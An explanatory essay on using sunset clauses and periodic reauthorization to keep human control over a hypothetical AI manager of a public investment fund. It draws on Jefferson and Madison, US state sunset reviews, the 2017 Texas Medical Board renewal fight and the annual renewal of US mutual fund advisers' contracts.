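# Sunset Clauses and Periodic Reauthorization for an AI Manager of a Public Fund

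## Authority that ends unless it is renewed

A sunset clause ends a law, a public body or a delegated power on a set date unless the people who granted it renew it. Since before American independence, legislatures have put such clauses in laws on taxes, armies, bankruptcy and, more recently, terrorism. The decision to renew is called a reauthorization, and it may change the power's terms or leave them as they were. If nobody renews the power in time, it ends, or lapses.

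Many governments own large investment funds. A government usually sets a fund's goals, limits and permitted assets in a mandate and leaves the daily decisions to a manager. So far these managers have been people, in private firms or public institutions. An AI manager would be an AI system with authority to make investment decisions within a mandate. A government that appointed one would need a way to take the authority back if the system invested badly, or if citizens came to want something different from their money. It would also want to stop each new majority from interfering with the portfolio. A sunset clause, which ends the manager's authority on a set date unless it is renewed, might serve both purposes, though this depends a good deal on how people behave as the date approaches.

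### What happens when nobody acts

Suppose a nine-member town council hires a manager for its $40 million reserve fund, and any decision about the manager takes five votes. Some years later, four members want to keep the manager, three want to end the arrangement, and two miss the meeting. Neither side has five votes, so an open-ended appointment would continue, while one with a sunset date that week would end. The sunset clause changes only the result of inaction, since the members, their opinions and the voting rule are the same in both cases.

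More generally, let K be the number of votes for keeping a power, E the number for ending it, and q the number a decision requires. An open-ended power survives unless E reaches q, while a power with a sunset clause survives only if K reaches q. The two rules give different results only when neither side has q votes. In a single council that decides by simple majority, this happens rarely, through ties, absences and abstentions. It happens much more often in a national legislature with two chambers and a president who can veto bills, since the chambers can disagree. It also happens when a full calendar keeps a bill from reaching a vote.

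When the manager's authority lapses, the town still owns $40 million of shares and bonds, and may owe money on purchases the manager agreed to the week before. The lapse default is what then happens to the activity, the assets and the existing commitments. The council could freeze the portfolio, move it into an index fund or sell it, and would do well to choose in advance. Some laws soften a lapse by grandfathering, which keeps permissions granted before the lapse valid until their own end dates. A council that is not ready to decide can also pass a short extension, which renews the authority for weeks or months.

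A sunset clause ends a manager's authority on a set date unless it is renewed, while a power to revoke at any time leaves the work to those who want a change. They must pick the moment, gather the votes and overcome any obstacles. The two are easy to confuse, and a council that can dismiss its manager on any day may seem to have more control than one that has set an end date. The two can also be combined, since a legislature that grants a power for five years can normally repeal it in the second.

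A review without lapse can look like a sunset clause because evaluators report on a set date, but the power then continues unless someone acts to change it. Norway reviews the manager of its oil fund this way about every four years. A sunset review is a formal evaluation meant to inform a reauthorization, and many US states attach one to their agencies' expiry dates.

A fixed term of office is different again, because it ends one person's tenure but keeps the office. When a central bank governor's term ends, the bank keeps its powers and somebody else exercises them. With an AI manager, the distinction could be less clear. A government might let one model's appointment expire but still require an AI system to manage the fund, which would be close to a term of office. Or it might let the delegation to AI expire entirely, which would be a sunset clause in the full sense.

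### Two predictions about the deadline

Supporters of sunset clauses expect the deadline to make evidence public, because the manager's backers need votes for renewal and must show results and answer criticism to win them. Supporters also expect the deadline to confine politics to known dates. A minister who dislikes a particular holding can object at the renewal, and has less excuse to contact the manager about it between renewals.

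Sceptics expect renewal to fail in one of two ways. If few people follow the subject, legislators extend the power routinely, without reading much. If a lapse would hurt many people, legislators can refuse to renew the power until they get a concession, a tactic known as hold-up. The concession may be unrelated to the power. A legislator with the deciding vote on a fund's manager might ask for a new road or want the fund to buy shares in a local employer.

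The cost of a lapse matters a lot to this disagreement because it affects how much a legislator who can block renewal can demand. If a lapse would cost the public $100 million, the legislator can in principle demand concessions worth nearly that much, but has much less to bargain with if a lapse would be harmless.

### Jefferson, Madison and the nineteen-year law

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued about whether every law should expire. On 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked Madison whether one generation has a right to bind another (*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its fruits without owning it outright (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Monticello archive). He concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end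 of 19 years", and that enforcing one for longer is an act of force (*Jefferson and Madison Letters*, 2025).

Jefferson chose nineteen years because he calculated that more than half of the adults alive when a law passes would be dead by then. The law expressed the will of those adults, and in his view their successors owe it nothing until they adopt it themselves.

Madison replied on 4 February 1790, calling the idea "a great one" but explaining why he doubted it. *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* treats constitutions, debts and ordinary laws separately, because expiry would harm each differently. A constitution that came up for renewal would lose the respect that age brings. Periodic revision would also stir up factions that might not otherwise exist, and a missed date could leave the country with no government. On debts, Madison argued that the living inherit improvements that the dead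 paid for. Some borrowing, such as borrowing to repel an invasion, benefits people not yet born as well as the living, and some mainly benefits posterity, as Madison thought was perhaps true of the existing debt of the United States. Nineteen years might be too short to repay either kind.

Madison thought the objections to letting ordinary laws expire were "merely practical" but of great force. Most property rights depend on statutes and would vanish if those statutes expired before anyone renewed them. People who wanted the old arrangement back would then fight people who wanted a new one. Even before the deadline, property would lose value, steady work would seem less worthwhile, and the shrewdest would profit at the expense of the rest. Something similar could happen to a fund that had to sell its assets if its authorization lapsed, because traders would start selling the same assets as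 soon as renewal looked doubtful.

Madison agreed that, because passing any law is difficult, a chance to reject an old law protects citizens from oppression better than a power to repeal it. But the same difficulty stands in the way of renewing good laws. Where society depends on a law, he wrote, an opportunity of rejecting it becomes "an insecure provision agst. anarchy". Making laws expire unless they are renewed therefore reduces the risk of keeping bad laws but increases the risk of losing good ones. Which risk is worse depends on the power. An unwanted army that nobody can disband is probably worse than an army whose funding must be renewed. For property law, having to renew it is probably worse than being unable to repeal it.

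Madison's own solution was to infer tacit assent when people live under a law and nobody positively objects. This inference seems reasonable for rules that everyone meets in daily life, but it is weaker for a delegated power that few citizens can observe, since their silence may only mean that they have not looked. Managing an investment fund, whether by people or by AI, is plausibly such a power.

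His letter nonetheless ends by granting the "utility of the principle in some particular cases" and praising expiry as a curb on burdens that one generation might unjustly place on the next. His division of public acts is also useful for thinking about a fund. The authority to manage a fund resembles an ordinary law and could expire without much injustice to anyone, but the contracts made under that authority resemble debts and would have to survive.

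### Information, transaction costs and rents

Madison himself secured an expiry date for the Impost Act, a tax on imports debated in the First Congress. Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation* that some members thought a sunset clause unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Madison answered that a revenue law of unlimited duration went against republican principle. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts argued that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal.

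Jacob Gersen, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, built the first systematic theory of temporary laws. He starts by observing that temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules". This difference matters because passing any law takes a great deal of time, procedure and bargaining, so the default often decides the outcome. A temporary law may be easier to pass at the start, but its supporters must go through the process again to keep it.

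The best argument for requiring repeated renewal votes is that they bring out information. Gersen traces this argument to Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* 26, a newspaper essay that defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Hamilton expected the limit to make Congress reconsider the army at least every two years and vote openly in front of its constituents, and he expected the opposition to use each vote to alert the public. Legislators would thus consider new facts, and even if there were none, someone would have a motive to warn the public about a bad policy.

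Hamilton thought a coalition acting against the public interest would find it harder to win year after year than to win once, which Gersen calls plausible but "by no means obviously correct". He compares a permanent law that raises military spending by 10 percent every year with a series of one-year laws that produce the same increases. A later legislature might well repeal the permanent law if it were clearly harmful. And if temporary laws are easier to pass, or if legislators look less closely the second time, expiry could produce more bad policy over the years.

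Expiry dates may also affect rents, which in political economy are gains that people obtain through political favour instead of by producing something. Gersen connects temporary laws both with organised interests' ability to lobby for rents and with legislators' ability to extract rents from those interests. It is unclear whether an expiry date would increase or reduce rents overall. The company that supplied an AI manager could not obtain a permanent privilege from one friendly legislature, which benefits the public. However, it would have a reason to court legislators before every renewal, and they would have a reason to keep it unsure of renewal.

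According to Gersen, expiry dates also strengthen the legislature against the executive and divide control of the agenda between present and future majorities. For a fund, this would mean that the government that chose an AI manager could not decide for its successors whether to keep it.

He sees a "potential political dark side" to temporary laws, but argues that they should be the rule in some well-specified areas, particularly for newly recognised risks where legislators know little and can expect to learn. An AI manager with a short record would seem to fit. In his American examples, Congress renewed the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, for three months in late 2005 and then renewed most of the expiring provisions in March 2006, but it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Those statutes set rules for private citizens and public agencies, whereas a fund holds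 assets whose prices move every day. A missed renewal date could therefore cost a fund more, or almost nothing, depending on what happens by default when the manager's authority lapses.

### How far AI runs public funds today

No national fund is known to have given an AI system authority to make its investment decisions. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund at more than $2 trillion, has publicly considered doing so. The Norwegian people own the fund, the Ministry of Finance sets its mandate, and Norges Bank, the central bank, makes the investment decisions independently through a unit called Norges Bank Investment Management. In March 2026, Reuters reported in *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* that fund officials said they would eventually let AI systems make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not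 yet, because the tools still made errors. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, expected some agents to eventually make limited decisions while staff monitored them.

The fund already uses AI for many other tasks. Chief executive Nicolai Tangen told a parliamentary committee in May that all 680 employees use it daily (Tangen, 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*). He also said that the fund had cut trading costs by 30 percent between 2023 and 2025, saving 4.8 billion kroner, and that AI was a significant part of the reason. One system searches news, government filings and local media for risks at the roughly 7,000 companies the fund invests in. It passes its warnings to human analysts, according to *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026).

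The share of transactions that the fund automates is a poor guide to how much judgement it has delegated. *Strategy 28*, Norges Bank Investment Management's plan for the years to 2028, reports that the fund makes 49 million transactions a year, 98 percent of them automated. The plan also commits the fund to technology that will "augment our judgment, not replace it". A program that executes a trade cheaply does little to determine what the fund owns. Tangen told Reuters that the fund does not automate investment decisions as some firms do, except that it uses AI to analyse when to trade.

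An AI manager's discretion would lie mostly in active management, which means departing from a benchmark index in the hope of a higher return or lower risk. Norway's benchmark is 70 percent equities and 30 percent fixed income, and the fund stays close to it. Tangen reported that the fund returned 0.28 percentage points less than the benchmark in 2025, its third year in a row below it. The difference since the fund began is still positive, at 0.24 points. A common measure of such a record is the information ratio, which is the average annual return above the benchmark divided by the yearly variability of that difference. A manager who beats the index by an average of half a point a year, with a variability of one point, has a ratio of 0.5.

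Kazakhstan has gone further than Norway by giving an AI system a vote on the board of its state fund, Samruk-Kazyna. In October 2025 the fund announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that the system, named SKAI, had joined its board of directors with voting rights. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance questions. SKAI has since taken part in a board meeting under the prime minister, but it is unclear whether its vote has legal force. Its seat also falls short of authority over a portfolio, because the seven human directors listed before it could easily outvote it and because Samruk-Kazyna is mainly a holding company for about $88 billion of state interests in oil, uranium, railways and similar industries.

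The United States may get new public funds. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, The Decoder reported. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and place it under seven human commissioners with five-year terms.

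## Sunset reviews of US state agencies

Most of the evidence on sunset clauses for public bodies comes from the American states. In 1976 Colorado's legislature passed a law that ended the state's regulatory agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. Congress had tried something similar on a small scale in 1972, when it limited each federal advisory committee to two years unless renewed. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, refined the idea and made it popular, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*.

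A general sunset law like Colorado's goes further than a single expiry clause. It requires legislators to review and renew agencies regularly, so every expiry date comes with a sunset review (Knee Regulatory Research Center, *There Goes the Sun*, 2026). According to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994), three other states passed general sunset laws in 1976 and nineteen more did in 1977. By the end of 1981, about 35 states had one. Ten of the laws covered only regulatory agencies, and another ten covered every agency that the legislature had created. Most states began with licensing boards and other small regulators, partly because these seemed manageable while legislators learned the work.

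Some legislatures still took on more reviews than they could handle. In 1977 Alabama's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did the same the next year. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982), a report for Common Cause, also describes how North Carolina gave up its sunset law in 1981. A state commission was about to report on the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions disliked what it planned to recommend. Under heavy lobbying, legislators took away the commission's staff and repealed the automatic expiry dates. They had also complained that the commission cost too much and took too much time.

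South Carolina repealed its sunset law in 1998 because the law had achieved so little. Over 20 years, state auditors did 117 reviews and recommended ending 15 programs or agencies, but the state eventually ended only two minor ones, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). The center also cites a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that replied had at some point adopted a sunset process, but only 16 still had one.

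Richard Kearney, a political scientist who surveyed the states in 1990, found that twelve had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Daniels reports that all of them except Illinois had legislatures poorly equipped for sunset reviews, with part-time members and few professional staff. A legislature that put an AI manager's authority on a sunset date would face the same difficulty, because judging investment results takes specialists it may not employ.

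### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas has had a sunset law since 1977. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure. The commission's twelve members are five legislators from each chamber and two members of the public. State law gives most agencies an expiry date about twelve years after their last renewal, and the commission starts its review roughly two years before that date.

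The agency begins by writing a self-evaluation that describes its functions, gives performance data and names its own problems. The commission publishes these self-evaluations on its website, and posted those for agencies with a 2027 sunset date in September 2025.

The commission's staff, about 30 people according to the Texas Comptroller, then investigate. They collect comments from the public in confidence, so a licence holder can criticise a regulator without the regulator finding out. State law gives them sixteen questions to consider for every agency, including whether it has met its goals and whether it duplicates another agency's work. A recent addition is whether the agency uses AI, how it oversees that AI, and how the AI affects its ability to do its job. The staff publish a report with recommendations.

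The staff present this report at a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify. The commission meets again to vote on its recommendations, which go into a sunset bill with a new expiry date. As with any other bill, legislators can remove the commission's recommendations or add their own, and the governor can veto the result. If no bill passes, the law abolishes the agency but lets it operate for up to one year while it winds down.

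The commission counts 603 reviews since 1977. Legislators have abolished 42 agencies and programs, about 7 percent of the reviews, and have merged another 54 or moved their work elsewhere. Since 2001, they have passed 80 percent of the commission's recommended changes to the law. The commission estimates that its work has saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it has received. That estimate probably depends on assumptions about what legislators would have done without the commission.

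Even when an agency lapses, its work may continue. In 2025 the Texas legislature passed neither of two bills to renew the Texas Lottery Commission, which the reviewers considered passive, and the commission ceased to exist on 1 September. The state lottery continued because legislators had moved it, in a separate act, to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, with a new expiry date in 2029. A government could similarly end one AI system's authority and move the portfolio to another manager on the same day.

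Texas also reviews public bodies that manage a great deal of money. The Employees Retirement System, which runs pensions for state workers, is due for review in 2029, and the Teacher Retirement System in 2035. The commission credits earlier reviews with strengthening oversight of the Employees Retirement System's board and making its alternative investments more transparent, neither of which involved choosing what the pension fund should buy.

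### Termination, amendment and reassessment

Studies of sunset laws tend not to distinguish between three outcomes: termination, in which the agency ends; amendment, in which it continues under changed rules; and reassessment, in which legislators look at evidence that could change their minds about whether the agency should exist. Legislators can terminate an agency without reassessing it, by letting its renewal bill fail, or renew it unchanged after a thorough reassessment.

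Termination is the easiest outcome to count. In 1981 Stephens sent a questionnaire to the officials who ran the reviews in all 35 states. All of them replied, reporting nearly 1,500 reviews since 1976, of which almost one in five ended in termination. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) compiled results from eleven states and found a similar share. But more than half of those reviews came from Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, and without Ohio the share falls by about half.

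| Where | Period | Reviews | Terminations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunset states (Stephens) | 1976–1981 | nearly 1,500 | almost 1 in 5 | almost 20% |
| Eleven states (Baugus and Bose) | 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same without Ohio | 2006–2014 | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission) | 1977–2025 | 603 | 42 | 7% |
| South Carolina (Center for Effective Government) | 20 years to 1998 | 117 | 2 | 2% |

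Many of the early terminations removed agencies that had already stopped working. Only one of the sixteen agencies that Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980 was still functioning. Terminations also seem to have slowed quickly. Common Cause counted 271 by 1982, and Kearney counted a little over 325 by January 1989, so the states may have ended only about 54 more agencies in seven years. The drop is large, although the two surveys may have counted differently and several states had stopped doing sunset reviews by then. Terminations did not necessarily shrink government either. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law and created 104 new ones over the same period.

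In Israel, by contrast, most of the temporary laws that law professor Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov studied did expire, as he reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all new laws in the first Knesset, the Israeli parliament, to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. One plausible reason most expired is that a legislature often makes a law temporary because the need for it is temporary, while a medical board or a lottery has staff, customers and supporters who want it to continue. A public fund is closer to the medical board, because savers and pensioners would still need somebody to manage the money after the manager's authority had lapsed.

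Legislators change agencies more often than they terminate them. In the Common Cause survey, they changed about one in three of the agencies they reviewed, or almost half if one excludes a single state that renewed a very large number without change. The most common reform added members of the public to licensing boards, which the licensed professions had often run themselves. Officials in about a third of the states also reported that agencies made improvements before their reviews began. This is perhaps the best evidence that an expiry date affects behaviour between votes, although these officials ran the reviews, and Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws since 1976.

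Baugus and Bose offer an explanation for why legislators value sunset reviews when they terminate so few agencies. They first expected that legislators used reviews to collect donations and favours from nervous professions. To test this, they checked whether party leaders controlled the committees involved and whether the majority party had packed them. Only one of the 25 states with enough information met both conditions, so they turned to a different explanation.

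According to that account, the governor directs an agency day to day and gradually pulls it away from what the legislature wanted. Legislators could respond by cutting its budget, but agencies usually sit inside large departments, and few people believe a threat to defund a whole department over one agency. An expiry date lets legislators threaten the single agency instead. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that with a sunset date ahead "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". This fits Gersen's view that expiry strengthens legislatures against the executive.

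The account is persuasive but limited, and the test that led to it is weak. Lobbyists can court a balanced committee as easily as a partisan one, and there is direct evidence that they did. Common Cause's Texas branch compared campaign donations with the legislature's response to the 1979 reviews and found that legislators adopted the fewest recommendations for the two professions that had donated most, law and real estate. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) also suggests that agencies with more influence and supporters resist change easily.

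Reassessment is the hardest to observe, and the evidence is mixed. Effort varied greatly. Tennessee's evaluators set aside 6,000 hours for its mental health department and fewer than 50 for four agricultural boards together, which seems a sensible way to divide scarce time. Alabama's three-hour session cannot have allowed much deliberation. Almost half of the states told Stephens that they lacked adequate measures of agency performance. In 70 percent of the states, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of respondents said that they heard only from the licensed professionals. *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981* (March 1982) gives a more hopeful picture of a process that began with trial and error and some mistakes but eventually became cost-effective.

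In Israel, Bar-Siman-Tov found that the Knesset's use of temporary laws differed widely from the theory that they serve as experiments, and concluded that his results challenge the supposed link between temporary laws and better regulation. Most of the laws in his study ended, but that is not evidence that legislators had learned whether they worked. Texas does roughly the opposite, evaluating its agencies extensively but terminating few of them.

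An investment fund's performance is easier to measure than a licensing board's, because anyone can compare the fund's daily return with an index. But a lack of measures was only one of the weaknesses state officials reported. Better measures would not increase attendance at hearings or reduce the influence of the company that supplies the AI manager.

### Spending and growth

Jonathan Waller's economics dissertation at Clemson University, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (2009), uses data on state spending and employment to compare states with and without sunset laws. Waller concludes that states with sunset programs spend less while providing more services. He attributes this to closer oversight of officials rather than to closures, because the effect is strongest in states that review every agency. However, Baugus and Bose quote a simpler comparison from the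 same dissertation, in which sunset states spend only slightly less and the difference is not statistically significant. The estimated saving therefore depends on how the statistical model adjusts for other differences between states.

Tanner Jones, of the company Vulcan Technologies, and Ryan Quandt, chief economist at the Cicero Institute, make a much larger claim in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They use state data from 1963 to 2022. Their main method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in GDP per head in states that adopted a sunset law and subtracts the change over the same years in comparable states that had not. If the two groups would have grown in parallel without the law, the difference is the law's effect.

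Quandt's summary, published by the Archbridge Institute, puts this effect at about 27 percent of real GDP per head, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The abstract deposited with the data for *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) gives 59.8 percent, or $14,000. The estimate is not stable, since the second percentage is more than double the first. The two sets of figures also imply different starting incomes, about $33,000 and $23,000 per head, so they probably come from different samples or versions of the model.

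Even the smaller figure is very large. To end up 27 percent richer after ten years, a state would have to grow about 2.4 percentage points faster every year. American GDP per head has grown roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, so passing a sunset law would have had to more than double the growth rate for a decade. In a state of four million people, an extra $9,000 each comes to $36 billion a year.

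It is hard to see how reviewing licensing boards could account for $9,000 per person per year. When Common Cause asked states for their total savings up to 1981, only six could give a figure, and the average was $1.8 million. Texas has reviewed agencies for almost half a century, and its commission's $1.1 billion in savings since 1985 comes to about $35 for each person now living in the state. Budget savings don't measure growth, and removing a needless licence can help workers and customers without saving the state money. But such gains would have to be hundreds of times larger than the savings to reach $9,000 per person per year.

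A more likely explanation is that the states that adopted sunset laws would have grown differently anyway. By Daniels's count, the first wave of adoptions ran from 1976 to 1981. The adopters included the oil producers Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, and the price of oil rose steeply in 1979. Alaska passed its law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. The states that had not adopted by 1982 included Michigan, New York and Ohio, where manufacturing was in decline. Jones and Quandt assume that, without the laws, growth would have been parallel after adjusting for measured differences between states, but only a very good adjustment would remove the effect of an oil boom.

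Their own checks support the same conclusion. When they exclude states without a close match, the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller", and some groups of adopters show negative effects. The gains also taper off after about five years. They then used synthetic control to study laws that make individual regulations expire. This method compares a state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path before the law. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Its 1991 law ends each new regulation within a year unless legislators renew it.

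The Cicero Institute's *New Research* presents the result as a gain of "roughly 27 to 60 percent" and calls the paper the most rigorous test to date. The institute campaigns for sunset laws and employs Quandt, so the estimate deserves close scrutiny, though this alone is not a reason to reject it. The authors have made their data and code public, and they describe the gain as a one-time improvement rather than permanently faster growth. That description fits the early rush of terminations. But a 27 percent rise in income is not credible as a causal effect of agency sunset laws.

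It is uncertain even whether sunset provisions raise or lower economic growth. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, finds that they reduce state regulation more than any other kind of review. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2022) showed that states with more legislation tend to have larger economies, and asked whether one causes the other. *The Effect of New Legislation on State Economies Within the United States* (2026), a Princeton thesis, repeated the analysis from a later version of their study and confirmed that adding provisions to a state's laws raises growth per head. If so, removing laws could sometimes slow growth.

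### The Texas Medical Board in 2017

The Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due for renewal in 2017. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission had finished reviewing it by February, and the review is one of 24 in the commission's *Sunset Report to the 85th Legislature* (2017). Nobody of importance wanted the board to close. Without it, no new doctor could get a licence, and some areas of the state already had too few doctors. Four other boards, including those for psychologists and social workers, were in the same position. Together the five regulated more than 200,000 jobs, according to Community Impact's *Legislature approves must-pass issue of special session* (2017).

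In May, a group of conservative House members called the Freedom Caucus, angry at their own party's leaders, used a procedural manoeuvre to kill more than 100 bills, as The Texas Tribune (2017) reported. Their delays also kept the House from passing a "safety net" bill to extend the boards before an important deadline, so the boards now depended on the Senate's version.

Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, presided over the Senate. He wanted a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use and another limiting local property taxes, but the House had not passed either in the form he wanted. On 24 May he said that the Senate would not move the renewal bill unless the House agreed to both. The House refused and attached the renewal to two unrelated bills, one of which extended a task force on deaths in childbirth. The Senate rejected both bills, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Lege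 Lines* (2017). The session ended on 29 May without a renewal.

Only the governor can call a special session. Greg Abbott called one for July and announced twenty subjects. The renewal came first, and he said he would add the other nineteen only after the Senate had passed it. The Senate did so within days, with no votes against, according to the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard. Abbott signed the renewal on 11 August, and the session ended four days later. Patrick got the special session he wanted, but neither the bathroom law nor the property tax limit passed that year.

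This was a fairly pure case of hold-up. The vote was unanimous, so it is hard to believe that any senator had objected to the board itself, and the commission's careful review played no part in the dispute. Patrick's leverage came from the harm a lapse would do to patients and doctors. That leverage was limited because the House was willing to let the deadline pass and the governor could call legislators back before the boards began to close. The renewal lasted two years instead of the usual twelve, so the legislature faced another deadline in 2019.

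The one-year wind-down would have been of limited use because the board's legal powers would have ended at its start. The board would have started to close on 1 September 2017 and could have continued some business for another year. But the Medical Practice Act, the law that the board enforces, would have ended that same day, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends*. For a fund, the authority to settle trades, collect dividends and hold assets would have to last as long as the wind-down.

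People who want smaller government disagree about what to do with the deadline. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, argues that special interests use the must-pass bills to enlarge government, and it wants to repeal the provision that makes those bills necessary. Agencies would then face something close to a review without lapse. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute argues instead that legislators should avoid automatic extensions and make the threat of expiry real, because agencies otherwise learn to wait out reviews. Both have a point. The fear of closure makes an agency answer a senator's questions, but it also lets legislators demand concessions before they pass the agency's renewal bill. Texas could reduce that leverage and keep some of the pressure on agencies by making a lapse hurt an agency's managers more than the public, as it did when it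 moved the lottery to another department.

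## The yearly renewal of US fund managers' contracts

Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the board of an American mutual fund must vote every year on whether to keep the firm that manages its money. This requirement is the closest existing parallel to a sunset clause for an AI fund manager, because the firm's authority ends if the vote fails.

A mutual fund pools the savings of many investors and usually has no employees. A management company, which the Act calls an investment adviser, typically creates the fund, recruits its first directors and then manages its investments for a fee. The directors are therefore supposed to bargain with the firm that recruited them.

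### A contract that needs a vote every year

Section 15 of the Act, in the US Code as *Contracts of advisers and underwriters* (2009), allows an adviser to work only under a written contract that the fund's shareholders have approved. The contract can run for two years, after which it continues only if the board or the shareholders approve it at least once a year. A majority of the independent directors (those with no ties to the adviser) must also approve the renewal in person at a meeting called for that purpose.

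The contract must also let the board or the shareholders dismiss the adviser at any time, without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice. The Act thus combines a sunset clause with a power to revoke, so directors must formally approve keeping the contract each year even though they can end it at any time.

The contract ends automatically if it is assigned, meaning transferred to another firm. Selling control of the adviser can count as an assignment, in which case the buyer needs a new contract and the shareholders' approval. The seller may keep its profit from the sale if the deal places no unfair burden on the fund and, for three years, at least three quarters of the fund's directors are independent of both the old and new advisers. The US Code forbids the directors to consider what the buyer paid when they review the new contract. A government could copy the automatic termination rule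 for an AI manager, so that a sale of the company that supplied it would end the AI's authority at once.

A lapse in the adviser's contract does fairly little damage. The fund owns its securities and a custodian (usually a bank) holds them, and neither arrangement depends on that contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates funds, lets a board appoint an interim adviser for up to 150 days while it seeks shareholders' approval for a permanent one. A director who threatened to block a renewal would therefore have much less leverage than Dan Patrick had over the Texas Medical Board.

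### What the directors must weigh

For thirty years the Act required a yearly vote but set no rules for how directors should prepare for it. In 1970 Congress required directors to request and evaluate the information they reasonably need to judge the contract, and required the adviser to supply it. Congress also added section 36(b), which allows the SEC or a shareholder to sue an adviser over excessive fees.

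The courts then had to decide what counts as excessive. In *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch Asset Management* (1982), a federal appeals court ruled that a fee breaks the law only if it is so large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have come from arm's-length bargaining. Judges applying this test consider six matters, known as the Gartenberg factors:

- the nature and quality of the adviser's services
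- the adviser's profit from the fund
- "fall-out" benefits, which are indirect gains such as new customers for the adviser's other products
- economies of scale, meaning whether costs per dollar fall as the fund grows and whether investors share the saving
- the fees of comparable funds
- the independence and conscientiousness of the directors

The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), in which investors complained that an adviser charged its mutual funds about twice as much as its institutional clients. The court also told judges to defer more to a board that had followed a careful process. The SEC had already built the Gartenberg factors into a disclosure rule, according to *Advisory Contract Approval*, an overview by the fund industry's Independent Directors Council. Since 2004, that rule has required funds to publish the reasons for each approval.

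A well-documented renewal therefore protects the adviser in court, and no investor is known to have won a trial under section 36(b). That protection gives boards a good reason to ask questions and keep records. It probably also explains why the published reasons are so cautious, since lawyers draft them with a possible lawsuit in mind. The factors are mostly about price, whereas a government deciding whether to renew an AI manager would care at least as much about whether it had kept to its mandate.

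### How boards have used the vote

Boards rarely dismiss a fund's main adviser, and Congress did not expect them to do so often. Before the 1970 amendments, a Senate committee observed that a fund "cannot, as a practical matter sever its relationship with the adviser". Investors choose a fund largely for its manager and may object if the directors replace that manager.

In 1997, the independent trustees of a small-company fund run by Louis Navellier, a well-known stock picker, declined to renew his firm's contract and brought in another manager. The shareholders refused to approve the replacement, Navellier's firm came back, and the trustees resigned and were then sued. A jury found in their favour, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2001). Few directors who knew of the case would be eager to do the same.

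Boards replace sub-advisers, the firms that a main adviser hires to pick the investments, more readily than main advisers. The main adviser usually recommends the change and keeps its own contract. An AI system is more likely to enter a fund as a sub-adviser than as the main adviser, so it could be easier to remove than the record on main advisers suggests.

In *Why Do Mutual Fund Advisory Contracts Change?*, Jerold Warner and Joanna Wu (2011) found both increases and decreases in the fee rates of American equity funds, typically by more than a quarter of the old rate. Increases tended to follow returns that had beaten the market, while decreases reflected economies of scale as funds grew. These results suggest that advisers and boards do renegotiate, but also that an adviser gains more from good results than it loses from bad ones, because rate cuts had more to do with a fund's size than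 with poor returns.

Legal scholars have been harsher. John Freeman and Stewart Brown (2001), in *Mutual Fund Advisory Fees*, found that mutual funds paid about 0.56 percent of assets a year to have shares managed, while public pension funds paid about 0.28 percent. They blamed the gap on directors who did not bargain. John Coates and Glenn Hubbard (2007), in *Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry*, disputed the comparison, arguing that the two fees pay for different services and that competition for investors restrains prices. The objection about services is fair, but different services probably do not explain the whole twofold difference.

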